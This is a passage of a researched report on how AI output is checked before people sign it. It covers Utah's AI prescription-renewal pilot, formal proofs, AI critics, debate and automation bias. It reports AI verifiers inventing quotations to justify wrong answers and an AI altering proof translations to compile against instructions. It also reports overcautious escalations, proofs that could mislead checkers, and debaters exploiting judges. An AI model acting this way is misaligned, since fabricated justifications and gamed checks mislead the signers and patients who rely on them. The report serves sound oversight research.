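g-AMIE's physicians approve every case. Under a pilot in Utah, physicians may eventually stop doing so. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, to let its AI renew prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of eligible drugs at 192, for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The service was open to patients by January 2026.

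The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system compares the label with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply.

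The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts or the case is too complex. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. After a limited number of renewals, a patient must see a clinician in person or by video before getting another.

Physicians do less checking as the pilot advances. Utah has since set stricter terms for newer pilots in which AI can recommend a new treatment.

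| | Doctronic's renewals | Newer pilots that start treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | A physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Condition for moving on | 250 prescriptions in that group of medicines, good results and state approval | At least 95% agreement with physicians, and no missed "hard stops", over hundreds of cases |
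| Phase 2 | Physicians review every renewal afterwards, for 1,000 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them |
| Phase 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review at least 10% each month, and every adverse event or disagreement |

A hard stop is a fact that must make the AI halt, such as pregnancy in a patient who wants acne treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's second phase as a check on only 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case.

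The 250-prescription threshold originally applied to all patients and drugs combined. Physicians might have reviewed mostly blood pressure tablets, leaving hardly any evidence about antidepressants before the AI began renewing them on its own. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately. The state may have required this from the start, because Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported a threshold for each drug class in January. The state has also removed butalbital (a sedative used in headache pills) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) from the list.

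#### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. The board's main medical argument was that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, who might otherwise stay on an outdated or unsuitable drug for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This was a fair answer about the patients using the service in April, but it did much less to address the board's point about reassessment, because in the third phase most patients would get renewals without a physician's review.

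Doctronic gives a better reply in its proposal to the state, where it argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. If that is true, the AI's questions may be more thorough than the check many patients get now. The fairest comparison would be with ordinary renewals in Utah, but a review of only the AI's decisions doesn't include those.

The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors remained wary. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

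#### Early results

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases in the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of them, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician thought the renewal was appropriate.

The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if one of the two physicians disagreed. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah made a more useful comparison, reporting that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But the reviewers relied on information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask an important question, a physician might not notice, and the case would count as agreement.

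The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and reviewers thought 31% of those escalations were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so would save physicians' time but make the first 250 reviews weaker evidence, because they would partly describe a more cautious system.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The disagreements it had seen carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

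Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial term ended in October 2026, and it could continue only if the state extended it. The state has arranged an independent review of the results and formed a working group with the medical board. In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah was adding pilots for acne care and postpartum physical therapy. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall short of the newer pilots' 95% requirement if the state measured agreement the same way.

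#### Whose name is on the prescription?

Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even in the later phases. According to the state's FAQ, this physician is accountable for the order, and a physician approves each renewal either directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Patients can still sue if the AI harms them, and the company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself.

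In the agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. This is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's further claim that licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". In *Duncan*, Gillum lost his engineering registration over a drawing that he had not reviewed and had not made sure anyone else had reviewed. Under this agreement, a Utah physician could put their name to a renewal without looking at it and keep their licence.

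The waiver is understandable, since few physicians would sign thousands of unseen decisions if each one put their licence at risk, but it removes much of their personal reason to insist on a good system. In the first phase, the physician's name means that a physician approved that patient's renewal. By the third phase, the pharmacist would have someone to call, but for most patients the name would not mean that a physician had considered their case.

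## Which checks AI can do before a person signs

An AI verifier is most useful when the signer can tell whether its results are right. The signer can confirm some results within a minute by opening a source, but has to trust the AI on others. The table orders five kinds of check from easiest to hardest for the signer to confirm.

| Check | How the signer can know the result is right | What the signer still has to judge |
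|---|---|---|
| Lookup in a trusted record | Open the record | Whether it is the right record, and what a match means |
| Formal proof | A small program checks every step | Whether the formal statement says what the document says |
| AI critique | Read the passage the AI points to | Whether the criticism is right, and what the AI missed |
| Debate between two AIs | Weigh the arguments and any evidence they quote | Which side is right |
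| AI verdict alone | Only from the AI's record on similar cases | Whether this case resembles those |

### Lookups

A lookup compares part of a document with a record the signer already trusts. For example, to check a quotation in a brief, a program searches the official text of the cited case for the quoted words. An auditor can match recorded payments to bank statements in a similar way. AI may help identify the citation, but ordinary software can do the comparison, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat it.

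A program that only looks up a citation can miss a false quotation. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives an example from a real court filing, which quoted *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* as saying that "the duty to supervise is nondelegable". The case is real and the reference is correct, but the sentence does not appear in the opinion. A program would have had to search the opinion's text to catch the error, as with the false quotations in *Fletcher*.

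The signer still has to decide what a match means. An accurate quotation may come from a dissent, or from a decision that a higher court later reversed. A genuine but unpublished decision also looks fabricated if the database doesn't include it. A lookup can find an omission only if somebody has a list of what should be there, such as a bank's list of all the accounts a company holds.

### Formal proofs

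A formal proof lets a signer rely on a result without following the argument. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI model's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous open problem in optimisation. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. On a cube, which has three dimensions and six faces, you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) states the conjecture that, for every polytope, this distance is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and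 faces, which would keep it from growing too fast. The model proved that no such polynomial exists.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports the disproof. Because the result came with a Lean certificate, Huiberts accepted it without having looked at the proof, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Nobody could have tested the counterexamples directly, because even the smallest has a number of dimensions that is about ten billion billion digits long (a figure for which Huiberts relied on an AI). Some of OpenAI's other results lack such a certificate, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats the company's warning that some results without a formal version "could have issues".

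Someone who had to certify that the conjecture is false would still need to confirm that the formal statement means this. They would read the formal definitions of a polytope, a face and an edge, and check that the theorem rules out every polynomial. If the definition of an edge accidentally excluded some edges, routes between corners would look longer than they are, and the kernel could accept a valid proof that didn't disprove the real conjecture. Reading the definitions takes expertise, but much less work than following 57 pages of argument.

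Lean's official guide, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, recommends extra precautions for AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, in case their code misleads the checker:

1. A person writes the statement in its own file, without a proof, and confirms that every definition it relies on has the intended meaning.
2. The AI supplies a second file with the same statement and a proof.
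3. A program called comparator confirms that the two statements match exactly, including their definitions.
4. Several independently written kernels check the proof.
5. Comparator confirms that the proof uses only permitted assumptions. This exposes any gap where the AI has put Lean's placeholder, "sorry", instead of a proof.

Only the first step needs a person's judgment about the mathematics. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, Kim Morrison advises people who publish AI-generated proofs to make that step easier by putting the bare claim in a file with no special notation and few or no definitions of its own.

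### When the formal statement is wrong

A small change in wording can turn a deep theorem into a trivial one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set of points has a highest value. The correct Lean version states that, if the set isn't empty, the function's value at some point is at least as high as its value at every other point. Without the condition that the set isn't empty, the statement is false, so Lean would never accept a proof of it. Another version swaps the order of "some point" and "every point", so that for every point there is some point where the value is at least as high. This is trivially true, because the value at each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a proof of this version, but the proof wouldn't show that the function has a highest value.

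Real projects contain similar mistakes. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal theorem about a series of random amounts, each of which should average zero given everything that came before it. The Lean version mistakenly required each amount to be known from what came before. An amount that is known in advance and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only series of zeros. The paper also points to a manuscript in OpenAI's collection about two-dimensional objects. Its Lean version omits the restriction to two dimensions, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

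In a large project, the meaning of one theorem may depend on hundreds of definitions and lemmas, but software can reduce how much a person has to read. In one example that Qiu and colleagues cite, a theorem depended on 227 items, and a program selected 14 of them for human review.

AI can help with this reading, but not reliably enough to replace it. Qiu and colleagues asked six models whether each of 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects matched its source. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best, judging 82.7% correctly. It caught 81% of the faulty statements and, as the paper's other figures imply, wrongly flagged about 14% of the sound ones. With a more structured prompt, it caught 93% of the faulty statements but wrongly flagged about 46% of the sound ones.

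A correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol rightly rejected one formal statement from a cryptography project, but it dismissed the actual flaw because of a false algebraic claim. A signer who used that explanation to repair the statement would have left the flaw in place.

AI can also hide an error while translating ordinary mathematics into Lean. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts judged translations of individual steps from students' proofs. The translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean would not compile the step as written, so the AI revised the translation until it compiled. This corrected the slip, although the AI had been told to preserve the student's meaning. A signer relying on such a translation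 would have a valid proof of a claim that their document doesn't make.

Few documents that professionals sign are mostly mathematics. Software specifications are probably the closest, and people can misread those too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of formal specifications for programming tasks, found 21 that were based on a misinterpretation of the task. A formal proof could show an engineer that a steel frame meets a building code's formulas for a given list of loads, but not that the list is complete.

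### AI critiques

Most professional claims have no formal proof, so a more widely useful check is for an AI to criticise the document and cite evidence for each criticism. If the AI reports that page 12 of a contract contradicts a sentence in the audit file, the signer can read page 12 and decide whether it does. A false alarm takes the signer a few minutes to check but shouldn't mislead them, provided they read the page.

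If the verifier finds nothing wrong, the signer has no such passage to read. How far the signer can rely on that result depends on the share of errors the verifier catches, which probably varies a lot with the kind of error.

Verma measured this for legal citations using seeded errors, which are mistakes a tester plants to see whether a checker catches them. He used about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. For each one, the AI received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page number. It had to decide whether the source supported the claim and explain why.

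Verma made the errors at three levels of difficulty. For easy errors, he replaced the citation with a case from an unrelated document. For medium errors, he used another case that the same document had cited earlier, so the topic was usually similar. For hard errors, he kept the right case and changed only the page number, for example from 105 to 112. He tested 14 configurations of 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

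| | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Catch rate, another case from the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Catch rate, right case but wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| False alarm rate | 4–44% | 5–52% |

Verma's change to the page number imitates a more serious problem than a wrong page number. The AI gets a real page from a real case on the right subject and has to detect that the page doesn't support the claim. Many of the false quotations in *Fletcher* would have given a checker much the same task.

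Verma examined the errors that GPT-5 missed. In one, the brief quoted a court on the need to analyse statements in context, but the page GPT-5 was given described competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a made-up quotation. In its explanations for about two-thirds of the missed errors, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have had more reason to trust the citation.

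A text search would have caught many of these. Most of the hard examples contained word-for-word quotations, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page. A firm should therefore check quotations with ordinary software and use AI for the rest. It could also make the verifier copy out the sentence it relies on, and use the software to confirm that the sentence is on the page.

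#### More errors caught, more false alarms

Verma then tried a stricter prompt, instructing the models to check quotations word for word, to ignore mere similarity of topic, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it did. Every model caught more of the hard errors but also raised more false alarms. The table gives some of the results for court opinions.

| Model | Catch rate for wrong pages, standard → stricter prompt | False alarm rate, standard → stricter prompt |
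|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.5% → 82.6% | 43.7% → 64.2% |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models more sceptical in general, not better at telling good citations from bad ones. That fits GPT-4o mini, which flagged most of the valid citations under the stricter prompt. But it seems to understate the improvement in Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the errors while its false alarm rate rose by one point. On briefs, its catch rate rose from 54% to 77%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%.

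The rates are approximate. Three legal analysts labelled a sample of the citations without seeing the intended answers and agreed with those answers 84–88% of the time. Some of the altered citations may still have supported the claim, and a model that accepted those was right. Verma assumed that the original citations were valid, but some may have been wrong, so a few of the "false alarms" may have been correct.

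Models released since Verma's study, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series, may well do better. But newer or larger models did not always do better within the study. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. A firm could measure its own verifier's catch rate by repeating Verma's method, since changing page numbers takes almost no work.

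His study tested AI alone, so it doesn't show how many errors a lawyer would catch with AI's help. Checking may also get harder as AI drafting improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models were better critics but wrote text that was harder to criticise.

### Debate between two AIs

A single critic may be wrong or misleading, and a busy signer may not notice. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who couldn't find the answer alone could still recognise the better case.

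Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* with 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, such as whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for these aircraft or only supported exploratory research. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

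Hearing both sides in a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, which could be the false one. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and no regulator would accept a signature from someone with that accuracy. The participants were also unfamiliar with the subject, whereas a lawyer judging a debate about a contract would bring a good deal of their own knowledge.

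Two further findings could help in designing a review. First, judges who felt sure were right more often. Participants who read a debate and judged alone or in groups were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, which they did in only 27.6% of judgments. Second, combining the judges' separate votes, with more weight for the confident ones, gave the highest accuracy, at 65.3%, while letting judges discuss the question after reading the debate did not measurably improve accuracy.

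Debate has done better elsewhere. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used disputed claims about COVID-19, human judges reached 70.1% accuracy after a debate, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. But Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Earlier experiments were just as mixed, but according to Carro and colleagues' review, debate helped more reliably when the debating AIs could see a text that the judge could not.

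Debate may also become less effective as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but the rate in every game fell as the AI under supervision grew stronger. AIs trained to win debates can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of arguing better.

A signer would also need to choose a question narrow enough to debate usefully. "Is this brief correct?" is too broad, but "Does page 371 support this sentence?" is about right, especially if each side has to quote the page. Debate helps less with omissions. If neither AI has seen a side letter that lets a customer cancel a contract, neither will mention it, and the judge won't learn about it from the debate.

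### Verdicts that the signer cannot test

Sometimes a signer has no practical way to confirm an AI's verdict. Any reasons the AI gives help only if the signer can evaluate them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people who believe an AI knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it inappropriately. This is a particular danger here because nothing would expose the mistake.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such task, judging proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can look up which of two proposals is better, and it may take years to find out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the experts felt strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

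Even on these relatively clear cases, the researchers estimate that another expert would pick the same proposal only 77% of the time. The best AI, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and almost all the other models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models well. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

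The same generation of AI was proving famous theorems, so these models don't judge everything badly. TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. But it shows that a model's skill at mathematics or programming is poor evidence of its judgment about research, so before relying on an AI check, a signer needs evidence from the same kind of task.

If the right answers eventually become known, a signer can test the AI's record. Chatrath and colleagues did this for clinical audits. They used one set of cases to choose the confidence threshold for skipping human review, then tested it on new cases, because a threshold may fit the cases used to choose it partly by luck. Such a test gives a reason to trust the system's verdicts on average, but not any particular one. It also depends on experts who can establish the right answers, and in TASTE the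 experts often disagreed.

### Why a second AI may miss the same mistakes

All of these figures describe how often a verifier catches errors in some test. It may catch fewer of a particular drafter's errors, because similar AIs tend to make the same mistakes. If a model has learned an outdated deadline for filing an appeal and puts it in a draft, a second copy of the model will probably approve it. Two different models can also make the same mistake if they learned from the same web pages or were given the same outdated memo.

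The overlap in misses matters just as much when a firm uses two verifiers. If each misses 40% of wrong-page citations, 16% of those errors get past both when their misses are independent, but 40% do when they miss the same ones. Verma reports how many errors each model missed but not how far the misses overlapped. The models from all three companies had trouble catching wrong-page citations, which is some reason not to assume that one would catch what another missed.

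Carro and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from panels of seven AI judges. They told some judges to hold false beliefs, then let the panels discuss each debate. In panels that drew on five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. That drop could be chance, but the gap between the two kinds of panel was too large to be. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In the mixed panels, they abandoned a right answer less often than a wrong one (11.1% against 27.8%).

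This supports using different models, but it doesn't directly measure how often a verifier misses its drafter's mistakes. The judges discussed one another's answers rather than checking a draft. The researchers also gave the mixed panels a variety of personas, which may explain part of the difference.

Shared mistakes can also distort the tests. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers in *LeanReviewBench*, and a person decided only the cases where Astra was unsure. If Astra was confidently wrong about a statement and GPT-6.1 Sol made the same mistake, the test counted Sol as right.

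Lean's guide describes running several independently written kernels to guard against shared mistakes, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all of them. Professional work has no exact equivalent, but a firm can give the verifier evidence that the drafter didn't use, such as the original contracts instead of the drafter's summary. Looking up cases in a database of court decisions also helps, because the database is independent of both AIs.

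A firm should also test its verifier on mistakes its drafting AI has made. A verifier that catches altered page numbers may still miss an outdated deadline that both models treat as current. The firm could keep a list of the errors its staff have found in AI drafts and test the verifier on those. This would probably still overestimate the catch rate, because the list would leave out any errors that neither the staff nor the verifier had noticed.

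## How well people catch errors in work they sign

An error that gets past an AI verifier reaches the person who signs. Researchers have measured how often people notice such errors, usually by giving them AI output that contains known mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where surgery or a panel of specialists can often establish the right answer. Researchers have far less evidence about lawyers and auditors, and even less about whether having to sign makes people check more carefully.

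Nearly all the experiments on working professionals took place outside their normal work, even when the cases came from real patients. A mistake could not hurt anyone, so participants may have checked less carefully than they do at work, although knowing that researchers were watching may have made them more careful.

### Clinicians who see a wrong answer from AI

In a randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians each read 200 knee MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, and decided whether a ligament had ruptured. They had an AI's diagnosis for only one of the two readings. Their average accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it.

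The clinicians still made 290 errors with the AI's help. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the same clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) cites the figure to argue that assigning and training a human overseer is poor evidence that the person can really override an AI, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

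The 45.5% is a share of the errors that remained after the AI had helped to remove most errors. The AI corrected 833 wrong readings and made 132 right ones wrong. It gave a wrong diagnosis in about 9% of readings, and the clinicians still reached the right one in about two-thirds of those. With its help, they were more accurate than the AI alone (about 91%). But all 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. A signer's assurance that they would have noticed a mistake is therefore weak evidence that they would have.

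The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists graded mammograms much less accurately when the grade suggested to them was wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists graded how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked, after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

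The AI in that experiment was imaginary, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. So the results show how strongly a wrong suggestion can sway an expert, but not how often this happens in practice. Warnings may not help much. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

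Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

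Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, but only three involved flawed advice, so the gap on those three was presumably larger. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

### Clinicians who approve AI drafts

Approving a draft is closer to what most signers do. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Physicians sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts without changing a word, according to epocrates. Yet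 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

The physicians reviewing drafts caught about one-third of the errors, a much lower rate than that of the clinicians reading knee scans. One likely reason is that the clinicians had to give a diagnosis, while the physicians could approve a draft by doing nothing.

Records from real clinics show how much physicians edit AI-drafted notes, but not how many errors they miss. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. These figures alone aren't worrying, because an accurate note needs no editing. But one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, which suggests they had very different ideas of what reviewing a note involves. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that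 included 141 UK general practitioners who used AI scribes, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of the documentation.

Human review can work well. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The improvement is probably smaller with AI drafts, because a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly, while speech recognition software often leaves a wrong word that makes no sense in its sentence.

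The physicians in Biro's experiments caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that a lawyer can find what a draft has left out only by redoing the work, which would make omissions harder to catch than false statements. But a physician who knows what a good reply should contain may notice a gap without redoing everything.

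Fox and colleagues found that AI verifiers were much worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. They gave eight verifiers pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single planted error. The verifiers scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%. A signer who uses an AI verifier should therefore spend more of their own time looking for omissions.

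### Lawyers and auditors

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, found no body of evidence on how often lawyers catch AI errors. A lawyer's certificate shows that the lawyer accepted responsibility, but without that evidence, it is unclear how well the lawyer's review works. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed fabrications even though the firm had told its lawyers in writing to check AI output independently.

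Court decisions can't show how often lawyers catch errors, because an error caught before filing leaves no public record. They do show that several people can miss the same error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which neither the lawyer who filed a document nor the trial judge noticed that it cited nonexistent authorities. The judge's order relied on those authorities, and an appeals court vacated it.

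In the closest experimental test, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, or without AI. Students who used o1-preview left some fabrications in their finished work, while those who used Vincent AI left about as many as students without AI. The choice of tool matters, but the students, unlike practising lawyers, did not risk losing a licence.

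Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) worried more about misleading summaries and misread cases than about false citations, which they considered easier to detect. The AI's stated confidence is a poor guide to where these subtler mistakes are. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), Meta AI gave confident wrong answers to 31.7% of 60 questions on Indian contract law, and its stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10.

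Auditors sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore a good warning. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's own estimate. Those who believed the evidence came from their firm's AI proposed smaller corrections than those who believed it came from a human specialist. An auditor who dismisses a correct warning leaves the error in the accounts.

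### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare results measured on different scales. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

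The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision.

For example, in one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. Its accuracy helped on one task but was partly wasted on the other.

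| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell real reviews from fake ones had little basis for overruling the AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find and analyse the studies. It found much the same pattern in 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers themselves checked only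 small samples of the agents' work, so individual figures may contain errors.

Neither analysis shows whether a signature rule is worthwhile. If the law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and AI helps. If the aim is to make an already good AI safer by adding a person, the average result is discouraging. But these are averages over very different tasks, many of them done by online workers who had no professional duty and knew little about the subject.

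### Overruling an AI that is usually right

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

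A physician who can overrule such a system will often do so wrongly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the AI and the physician make mistakes independently. In 100 of the hard cases, the AI would be right and the physician wrong in about 53, while the physician would be right and the AI wrong in about 6. If the physician overruled the AI at every disagreement, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%. On the emergency cases, the physician would make about 42 harmful overrides and 9 useful ones.

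The power to override is still valuable when the physician knows something the AI doesn't, for example that a test result belongs to another patient. A sensible rule would have the physician look for such evidence and give a reason for overruling. Preferring a different diagnosis is a weak reason if the AI has a much better record on similar cases. Microsoft's comparison doesn't show how well physicians would review an AI's diagnoses, because the physicians in it made diagnoses themselves, and they were generalists facing cases chosen for their difficulty.

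### Does accountability make people check?

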